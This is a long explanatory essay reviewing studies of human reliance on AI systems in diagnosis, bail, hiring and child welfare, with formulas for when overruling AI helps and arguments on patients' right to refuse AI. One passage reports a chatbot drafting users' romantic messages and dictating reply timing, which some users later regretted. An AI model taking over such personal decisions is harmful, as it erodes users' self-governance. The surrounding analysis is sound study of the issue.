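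Relying on the sources was sensible, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought the sources supported its answer and on 66% of the others. But the study doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

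An explanation is most useful if it makes the conclusion easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. A link to last year's scan would let the surgeon see whether the nodule has grown. A coloured patch over the nodule would only show her where the system found something suspicious, which she probably knew already.

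Showing users estimates of an AI's accuracy has had some success. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation. The researchers calculated the rating from three other language models' assessments. The group that saw these ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

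The trial can't show which part of the display helped. A higher score also doesn't show that the doctors relied more on their own judgment, because a doctor who rejects a recommendation when the light turns red may have deferred to three models instead of one. That may be good for patients, but it would fail whenever all the models made the same mistake.

Another proposal is to make people answer before they see the AI's conclusion, so that they have their own view to compare with it. Every doctor in the study by Chanda and colleagues did this, and they still gave up right answers in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. No group saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell whether doctors would have done worse in that order. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a 2026 randomised trial that *AI Consilium* describes. Doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional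 resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors can diagnose better overall without catching more of the AI's mistakes, so this result doesn't settle whether answering first protects them from those mistakes.

The clearest rise in rejections came in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without pay or feedback. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 8% compared with 12%, so they weren't just more suspicious of it. But they solved only 46% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, whereas 64% of people with the same incentives solved the one puzzle they did without it.

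Hospitals would find this hard to copy. A radiologist may not learn for years that a nodule she and the system called harmless was cancer. Time is also scarce. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72% with the limit, 75% without).

### Handing personal decisions to a chatbot

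Researchers can count mistakes in puzzles and diagnoses because they know the right answers, but they don't know whether someone should leave her husband. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, therefore looked for conversations in which the user might lose touch with the facts or with their own values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

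Researchers looked for three risks in conversations with Claude: that the user would form distorted beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some relationship conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for the user over 50 to 100 exchanges or more and gave instructions such as how many hours to wait before replying. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

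These users could have rejected every draft, and each draft may have been good advice. In Mackenzie's terms, they had self-determination, but some may have lacked self-governance, because the messages expressed wishes they hadn't formed themselves. Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful only if it leads people to believe falsehoods or act against their values. By that standard, a shy man who asks for help with wording and recognises the result as what he meant would not be harmed.

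The researchers could rarely see which had happened. Only 0.018% of conversations contained signs, such as regret, that a user had acted against their values. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message have little reason to return and tell the chatbot. A version of Claude rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

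Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than average. They may have had good reasons to hand over a decision, or they may have enjoyed being told what they wanted to hear, so a company can't treat users' satisfaction as evidence that they are directing their own decisions.

### Loss of skill

Laitinen and Sahlgren worried that habitually delegating decisions might weaken a person's capacity to make them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others.

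The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The average number of adenomas found per patient also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The later patients were younger and more often male, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors also seem to have been busier, and hurried doctors may miss more. Judging by the paper's figures, eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical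 AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in 2025, warned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully on days when the AI was off, because they had got used to it pointing out suspicious spots. They had 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Less careful searching would be no better for patients, but doctors could probably recover from a lapse of attention faster than from a loss of knowledge.

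A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, their rates before and after the AI period were no different. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, also calls that study's results reassuring.

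The Norwegian trial had a longer follow-up and a comparison planned in advance, but it included only six experienced doctors, and a modest loss of skill remains possible. It also used a different AI system and measure of success. Together, the studies show that loss of skill in colonoscopy is a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that it occurs.

Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill doesn't necessarily make someone less able to run their life. Someone who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars and still get where she wants to go. But an endoscopist needs her skill at finding adenomas to notice when the AI has missed one.

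### Trust or inability?

Suppose two surgeons, Kavita and Joan, accept every one of the system's findings for a year. Kavita has compared its record with her own, found that it makes fewer mistakes, and decided to follow it unless a case falls outside what the developers tested, which hasn't happened yet. Joan can no longer read a scan without the system's marks on it. The hospital's records look the same for both surgeons, but only Kavita has used her judgement about whom to trust. Joan is formally free to reject the findings but can't assess them for herself.

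Experiments with wrong advice can't by themselves distinguish the two surgeons. Kavita's policy of following the system is sensible, but she will still accept some of its 20 mistakes per 100 because she can't identify them either. The hospital would need to know how the surgeons respond when the reasons for trusting the system change. For example, it could tell them that the system performs badly on images from a new scanner. Kavita should then start checking those images or ask a radiologist to read them. If Joan notices the problem but can only go on accepting the findings, she lacks the ability to judge them.

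The hospital could also ask each surgeon to read some old scans without the system. If Joan does no better than guessing, she is unable to judge. If she reads the scans well, her problem may be lack of time, fear of blame or inattention, which call for different remedies. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that inattention is common, since people who received pay and feedback caught twice as many mistakes without being taught how to solve the puzzles.

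Asking the surgeons what would make them reject a finding is more useful than asking whether they think for themselves, provided that someone later checks whether they rejected findings when those conditions arose. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee doctor said in an interview that they "would never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Most of the trainees said that doctors remained responsible for the decision, though three recalled cases in which an AI's output had nearly swayed them.

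Diane can't read scans any better than Joan can, but she is no less autonomous for it, because she can still decide whose reading to trust and what to do about her lung. Joan's inability matters because Diane relies on her as a second judge. If the surgeon and the system read 100 scans independently, and the surgeon gets 30 wrong and the system 20, with 10 of those errors shared, they agree on 70 scans and are wrong about 10 of them, or 14%. If the surgeon just repeats the system's reading, they agree on all 100 and are wrong about 20, or 20%. Diane would hear "we both think it's cancer" in either case, and she couldn't tell whether the second opinion was a copy of the first.

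## Are decisions better when people may overrule the AI?

Diane gets a real second judgement only if her surgeon sometimes disagrees with the system. But the surgeon will reject some correct findings along with the wrong ones, so whether patients benefit from the surgeon's power to overrule the system depends on how many of each she rejects.

### The break-even point

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a nodule is cancer. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. Let h be the probability that the person overrules it when it is wrong, and f the probability that she overrules it when it is right. The final decision can be correct in two ways. Either the AI is right and she leaves its conclusion alone, or the AI is wrong and she overrules it. Adding the two probabilities gives the joint accuracy:

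a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

If nobody could overrule the AI, accuracy would simply be a. Overruling therefore changes accuracy by (1 − a)h − af, which is positive only if:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being correct. An AI that is correct 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong conclusion as a correct one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

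| AI's accuracy (a) | Wrong conclusions overruled (h) | Right conclusions overruled (f) | h/f | h/f must exceed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 9 | 90.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 5 | 9 | 86.0% |
| 98% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

The person in the last row is as discerning as the person in the first, but she now lowers accuracy by almost four points. The better AI makes only two mistakes per hundred conclusions for her to catch, and she may wrongly overrule some of the 98 that are correct. A hospital could easily miss this, because it would see joint accuracy rise from 90.5% to 94.1% after buying the better system and might not ask how accurate the system would have been alone.

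In a yes-or-no decision, this condition simply means that more than half of the overrulings must be right. Diane's surgeon fails this test if she always follows her own view, because she and the system disagree in 30 of every 100 cases and she is right in only about 10 of those. But if she overruled only the 13 findings she was most sure were wrong, and was right about 8 of them, joint accuracy would rise from 80% to 83%, even though she still reads scans less accurately than the system.

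If there are more than two possible answers, she may replace one wrong answer with another, so h in the formula should count only the cases where she overrules the AI and gets the right answer. Both h and f can also change with pay, feedback and working conditions, as the experiments on wrong advice suggest.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whereas a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless operation. Let B be the average harm that a correct overruling prevents, and C the average harm that a mistaken one causes. Overruling then does more good than harm if h/f exceeds a/(1 − a) multiplied by C/B. Among 1,000 patients, the person in the first row of the table makes 50 correct overrulings and 45 mistaken ones. If C is twice B, her overrulings leave patients worse off even though they raise accuracy. The person in the second row makes 50 correct overrulings and 90 mistaken ones.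 If B is twice C, patients benefit even though accuracy falls.

How sure the surgeon should be before overruling the AI also depends on what the AI found. Suppose a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an operation on a harmless scar. She should then be more than 91% sure that the nodule is harmless before she overrules a finding of "cancer", but a 9% chance of cancer is enough to overrule a finding of "harmless". "Ten times as bad" is a value judgement, though, and Diane, who sings for a living, may not share it.

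### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern people who were free to overrule the AI.

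The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Across the 370 comparisons they collected, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But people with an AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

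The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was equally accurate at the two tasks shown here.

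| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people overruled the AI when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong, for a net loss of four correct conclusions per hundred. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes per hundred, or 63%, and more if they also overruled any of its correct answers.

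Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI working alone sets a demanding standard. A hospital often doesn't know in advance whether its surgeons or its system will do better, and choosing the winner after the experiment favours whichever was lucky. The average also hides a difference between kinds of work. The combination fell short of the better one alone by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image, although that lead could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work gives people and AI different parts to do, whereas in most of the decision experiments both made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers.

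Most of these experiments predate the spread of chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The two collections of studies hardly overlap, so the pattern doesn't seem to be limited to older systems.

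The newer analysis has its own weaknesses. AI agents found the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most of the research on generative AI can't show whether people's freedom to overrule the AI helped.

In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. But it fits the formula, because someone who handles the part she is good at doesn't have to work out which of the AI's conclusions on the other part are wrong.

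### Outcomes nobody sees

Researchers know the right answers in an experiment, but outside the laboratory, overruling an AI often prevents anyone from learning whether overruling it was right. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge jails him instead. Nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime if released. But if the judge releases someone whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and the police arrest him a week later, everyone can see the mistake. A manager who turns down an applicant likewise never finds out how well that person would have done the job.

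In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in a study of 62 judges and 37,855 bail cases in a large American city from 2016 to 2020. A simple points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime, so the researchers could judge them by a single standard.

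The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore saw similar defendants, but some judges released more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a judge releases 70% of defendants, 12% of those released miss court or get arrested again. The figure is 13% for a judge who releases 80% and 14% for one who releases 90%. A line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate for all defendants, including those whom most judges would have jailed.

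Angelova and colleagues drew such lines separately for defendants below various risk scores. From these lines, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released everyone below a given score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look unskilled merely because she released more people.

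About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

These results depend on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the researchers could only have made the most and least favourable assumptions about jailed defendants, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and made cautious assumptions about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%. The results also held when they counted only violent crime or weighted offences by their cost to society. A harder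 problem is that they had to measure crime by arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

It is also unclear whether judges elsewhere would do as badly. The judges in this study usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the algorithm's scores, and most hearings lasted under five minutes. A judge with time to question the defendant might learn something useful, or might misjudge him more often.

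In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) dealt with the missing outcomes differently. They studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. After the firms began using the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because half of the employees whose departures were recorded had left within 99 days.

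Managers who more often made exceptions to the hiring test's ratings hired people who left sooner. Compared with an average manager at the same location, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't capture, their hires should have stayed longer.

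Hoffman and colleagues studied rejected applicants by looking at people whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Applicants who are still available months later may differ from those who found other jobs. The firms' records also omitted job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had declined would appear to have made an exception. The main result held when the researchers looked only at groups with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes this explanation less likely. They also found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, though they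 had productivity figures for only about a quarter of hires.

The hiring study is still weaker evidence for abolishing discretion than the bail study. It compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and those few exceptions may have been worth making. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's judgement could be more valuable for skilled jobs, or when the manager will work with the people she hires.

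### What successful overrulers know

The judges who beat the algorithm differed from their colleagues in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, though they overruled it no less often and for similar kinds of defendants. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

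To identify its better judges, a court would therefore have to check how their overrulings turned out rather than count them. This seems possible, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second. But it is slow, and even with several years of data, Angelova and colleagues considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

Information that the system lacked also helped child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers answer a hotline and decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each call from 1 to 20. It later discovered that a fault had made the tool read some records as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores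 workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown.

The workers had compensated for many of the errors without knowing about the fault. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that they were right to treat the two groups differently. More than half of the investigated calls whose scores were too low led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

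The workers could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still contained what the tool had misread. Lange counts such independent evidence as one exception to deference. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. A worker who had started after the tool arrived, or who saw only the score, might have caught far fewer of its errors.

The workers were less successful when scores were too high. The tool flagged the riskiest calls for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call. Workers dropped 34% of all flagged calls and 43% of those flagged by mistake. They could evidently tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent, but that alone doesn't meet the break-even condition. Unless at least about 40% of the flags were mistaken, most of the flags that workers overruled were correct.

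That doesn't make those overrulings wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no record of what happened to children after calls the county never investigated, so they used the recalculated score as their main benchmark. That score is only a prediction, and it omits some good reasons for leaving a family alone, such as a recent investigation that found nothing. The study is good evidence that people can notice a faulty system, but it doesn't show that letting workers overrule the system made children safer.

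How often people overrule an AI also depends on the consequences they may face for doing so. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judges. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

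Elections may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain shortly before they faced re-election, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Their formal power to overrule was the same before and after the election, but they used it differently. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the public gained little from the judges' caution.

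### Letting the AI limit the options

If people overrule the AI wrongly more often than rightly, a designer can let the AI remove some options and leave the person to choose among the rest. Suppose there are four possible next steps for Diane's nodule: surgery, a biopsy, another scan in three months, or no further action. The system disables any it classifies as clearly unsuitable, and the surgeon picks from the others.

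Let c be the probability that the best option remains available, and s the probability that the surgeon picks it if it does. Joint accuracy is c × s. If c is 95% and s is 85%, accuracy is about 81%, so the restriction helps if she would have chosen correctly only 75% of the time from all four options. These numbers are also invented. The drawback in this example is that five patients in every hundred cannot get the best option, however good the surgeon's judgement is.

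The number of options the system permits determines how much the decision depends on the system and how much on the surgeon. If the system leaves only one option, the surgeon can neither add errors nor correct the system's. If it leaves all four, accuracy depends entirely on her. Leaving two or three can produce more accurate decisions than either extreme if the system is good at ruling out bad options and the surgeon is good at choosing between plausible ones. The designer could add a button that restores the disabled options, but then the break-even condition applies again, because the surgeon will sometimes restore options that the system was right to remove.

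An experiment with simulated drones measured how people felt working under such limits. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) showed 274 people ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble, for instance because of strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing. Everyone saw six actions but could choose from one, two, four or all six of them, depending on their group.

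People with only one selectable action saved the most drones and decided fastest. This is weak evidence about whether restrictions improve decisions, because the researchers made sure that the right action was selectable in all nine scored rounds, so people with only one action were right whenever they chose it. With a fallible AI, they would have crashed the drone every time the AI was wrong.

The effects on how people felt are more informative. People who could select only one action felt less autonomous than those in every other group, and they found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The difference in felt autonomy was small after the first round and larger later. But people with two actions didn't feel significantly less autonomous than people with six. Removing poor options may therefore reduce workers' sense of autonomy only a little, as long as they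 still have a choice.

But people can feel autonomous without having control. Tess felt free when she agreed to surgery, although the hospital would have overridden her refusal. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that employers could keep workers content with "pseudo-choices" that make no practical difference. A surgeon who could only ever choose between the system's recommendation and an absurd alternative might report feeling as autonomous as a colleague with two serious options.

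Faas and colleagues also found that, among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous made more accurate decisions. But success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than autonomy making them more accurate, because participants learned whether they had saved the drone before they answered the questions about autonomy.

Taking away people's power to overrule an AI may also fail to stop them from doing it. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some officers began to manipulate the data to get the decision they wanted. This is worse than open overruling, because the bank's records then show the system's decision but not the officer's.

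### What accuracy leaves out

An algorithm's prediction of who will miss court doesn't settle how many people a city should jail to prevent it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the judges had released everyone, 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again. The judges released 83%, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again, which comes to about 13.2 per 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would thus have freed 17 more people in every 100 and led to roughly 1.5 more cases of misconduct. A judge who overruled the algorithm because she thought freeing those people justified the added misconduct would not be making a mistake about risk. The comparison with the algorithm rightly leaves out such disagreements, so the finding that judges do poorly applies only to their predictions.

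An average also doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. Angelova and colleagues compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict in this court. Elsewhere, an official might have to accept slightly lower accuracy to stop a system from repeatedly failing the same group.

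Letting people overrule a system can also be worthwhile as protection against a fault like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose a system is normally right 98% of the time, and a person who overrules half of its wrong conclusions and 5% of its right ones reduces accuracy to 94.1%. If a fault cuts the system's accuracy to 60%, overruling at the same rates raises it to 77%. Her overruling therefore improves average accuracy only if the system is faulty more than about 19% of the time. It could still be worthwhile for much rarer faults if they did far more damage than ordinary mistakes, or if she overruled sparingly until something seemed wrong.

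All of these calculations need a right answer to measure decisions against. They apply when the surgeon decides whether Diane's nodule is cancer, and they may justify limiting the surgeon's power to overrule the system. They don't apply in the same way when Diane decides whether to risk her voice for a longer life, a choice whose value lies partly in her making it herself.

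## May people refuse AI in decisions about them?

Diane may refuse surgery whatever the AI system found, and her surgeon has to respect that. Suppose another patient, Nadia, wants a diagnosis and will probably accept treatment, but asks that no AI system read her scan. If the hospital used one anyway, it wouldn't be doing anything to her body without her consent, so it is harder to say which of her rights that would violate.

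### Refusing a treatment and refusing a tool

In medical ethics, a competent adult's right to refuse treatment is settled, and others can respect a refusal by doing nothing. But doctors have mostly decided for themselves how to reach a diagnosis. A patient doesn't choose which textbook her surgeon consults or which stain the laboratory uses on her cells.

It is unclear whether AI should be an exception. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on four online workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, software developers, lawyers and patient representatives. The participants discussed a test for early signs of oesophageal cancer, in which the patient swallows a sponge on a string to collect cells and an AI system helps to analyse them. A patient can certainly refuse to swallow the sponge, but it is much less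 clear whether she can provide her cells and then forbid the AI analysis.

The pathologists and developers were wary of treating AI differently from other sophisticated technology, since laboratories don't currently tell patients how they process slides. Ethical and legal experts added that Britain's National Health Service doesn't generally let patients choose the method of diagnosis, and that offering such a choice might be unethical when resources are scarce. But workshop participants also worried that it might be unethical to leave patients who distrust AI with no other option.

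Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, consider patients who object to their doctors' use of large language models. They argue that patients have strong claims about what others do to their bodies, who receives their health information, and decisions that directly affect their care, but less clear claims about the tools a doctor reasons with. They find a closer parallel in a trainee who takes part in an operation, because patients have a recognised interest in knowing who contributes to their care. A trainee can leave the room, but a language model may be writing up notes, searching the literature and suggesting treatments all at once, so the doctor has to ask the patient which of these she objects to.

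Nadia is asking the hospital not to run the system on her scan and to have a radiologist read it instead. Temsah and colleagues consider a request to refrain from something easier to justify than a request for somebody's time, particularly when refraining protects a patient's privacy. But if the hospital grants only Nadia's first request, she will have no diagnosis.

### Three grounds for refusing

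In 2020, the Danish philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm first defended a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning, on three grounds.

**The doctor's role.** Doctors help patients form preferences and values and act on them. A surgeon who asks Nadia what frightens her may help her discover that she dreads a long recovery more than a small risk of death. A system that goes straight from the scan to a treatment plan would skip that conversation. Even a diagnosis can depend on the patient's values. Stanford HAI describes work by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and colleagues on borderline cases, where telling a patient about a possible problem may lead to an invasive procedure she didn't need. Creel concludes that AI should adapt to each patient's attitude to risk, which is a reason to improve the system rather than refuse it. If the surgeon reads the system's report and then talks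 to Nadia as before, Nadia still gets the same help from her. The doctor's role is therefore a stronger reason to refuse AI treatment planning than a system that only marks nodules.

**Bias and opacity.** *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) cites a widely used algorithm that selected patients for an extra-care programme. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the percentage of black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the developers used few scans of people like Nadia, she has good reason to doubt the system's findings about her.

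Doctors can be biased too, and may struggle to say how they recognised a tumour. Ploug and Holm reply that a doctor can at least answer questions. "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours, and they all had this" is a reason, and a doctor can fit the explanation to what the patient understands and needs to decide. That does set doctors apart from a system that only outputs a score. But the concern about bias would largely disappear if good tests showed that the system worked well for people like Nadia.

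**Effects on society.** A patient may fear what AI will do to health care in general, for instance that doctors will lose their skills or hospitals will come to depend on a few companies. These fears don't depend on whether the system would be right about her. By 2023, Ploug and Holm thought the best justification for a right to a diagnosis made entirely by doctors was that it protects the patient as a political actor. They require her concerns to be rational and to satisfy "public reason", which roughly means that she could justify them to people who don't share her religion or outlook.

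This is the only one of the three grounds that would clearly still hold if the system became more accurate than any doctor. A hospital might object that Nadia can vote or campaign against medical AI without taking up a radiologist's time. The best answer is that she would still have to take part in something she thinks is harmful while she campaigned, much as a pacifist who votes for peace may still object to being conscripted.

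The right wouldn't extend to all equipment that uses AI. Nadia could insist that a radiologist make the diagnosis, but she presumably couldn't insist that the hospital find a scanner with no AI in its image-processing software.

### Does the patient need a good reason?

One reply, which appeared in the same journal in 2020, accepts the right but rejects the appeal to patients' rational interests. A hospital that honoured only rational refusals would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Suppose Nadia objects because the developers tested the system on very few people like her, while another patient, Samuel, believes that God forbids a machine to pass judgement on his body. The hospital would have to tell Samuel that his faith was unreasonable. Doctors don't do this when a competent Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. The reply therefore bases the right on individual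 autonomy and social pluralism, and limits it in three circumstances:

- respecting the refusal would conflict with the doctor's duty not to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment;
- the right would cost too much to implement;
- the right would deprive other patients of adequate care.

The reply seems right about the hospital's duty to refrain. Samuel shouldn't have to defend his theology to keep his scan out of a computer. But reasons may matter when a patient asks for somebody else's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist needs five minutes to read a scan with the system's help and fifteen without it. Each refusal then takes ten extra minutes, in which she could have read two other patients' scans. If the queue is six weeks long, those patients might fairly ask whether Samuel has a serious objection or just a mild preference. The hospital could ask how much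 the matter means to him without asking whether his belief is true.

If the system became much better than radiologists, the limit concerning harm could eliminate the right to refuse AI, because any unaided reading would expose the patient to avoidable harm and a doctor could always decline to provide one. But doctors often offer a second-best treatment to a patient who rejects the best one. A surgeon may operate on a Jehovah's Witness without transfusion, although this is riskier, because the patient would be worse off without the operation. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could read Samuel's scan unaided as long as her reading was still worth having and he understood that it was less reliable.

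### A second opinion from another machine

In their 2023 paper, Ploug and Holm argue that a right to a second opinion would protect patients from AI errors better than a right to refuse AI. They find three weaknesses in refusal. It lets Nadia avoid a mistaken AI diagnosis but gives her no way to correct one. It also deprives her of the system's benefits. And as those benefits grow, she will be more tempted to give up her right to refuse, just as people click through consent forms to get the service they want.

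A second opinion avoids these problems because Nadia can use the system and still check it. The health service would have a duty to arrange the check, which another AI system could carry out. Ploug and Holm expect that automation bias and loss of skill may leave fewer doctors who can give an independent view, and that an AI opinion may cost less. The second system must be substantially independent of the first, because the first would repeat any error if given the same scan. Ploug and Holm suggest letting patients choose between a doctor and a machine, but accept that evidence may eventually justify offering only the machine.

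They also defend a right to be offered an AI diagnosis that no doctor can explain, if it is likely to be better than a doctor's. Patients would need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between it and the staff. This would allow Nadia to refuse AI and Diane to demand it.

How much a second system helps depends on how independent it is of the first, and Ploug and Holm call for more work on this question. Suppose two systems each misread 20 of every 100 scans. If their errors are unrelated, about 6% of the findings they agree on will be mistaken. If their developers trained them on much the same images and they share 18 of their 20 errors, 19% will be mistaken, hardly better than the 20% when a surgeon just repeats one system's reading.

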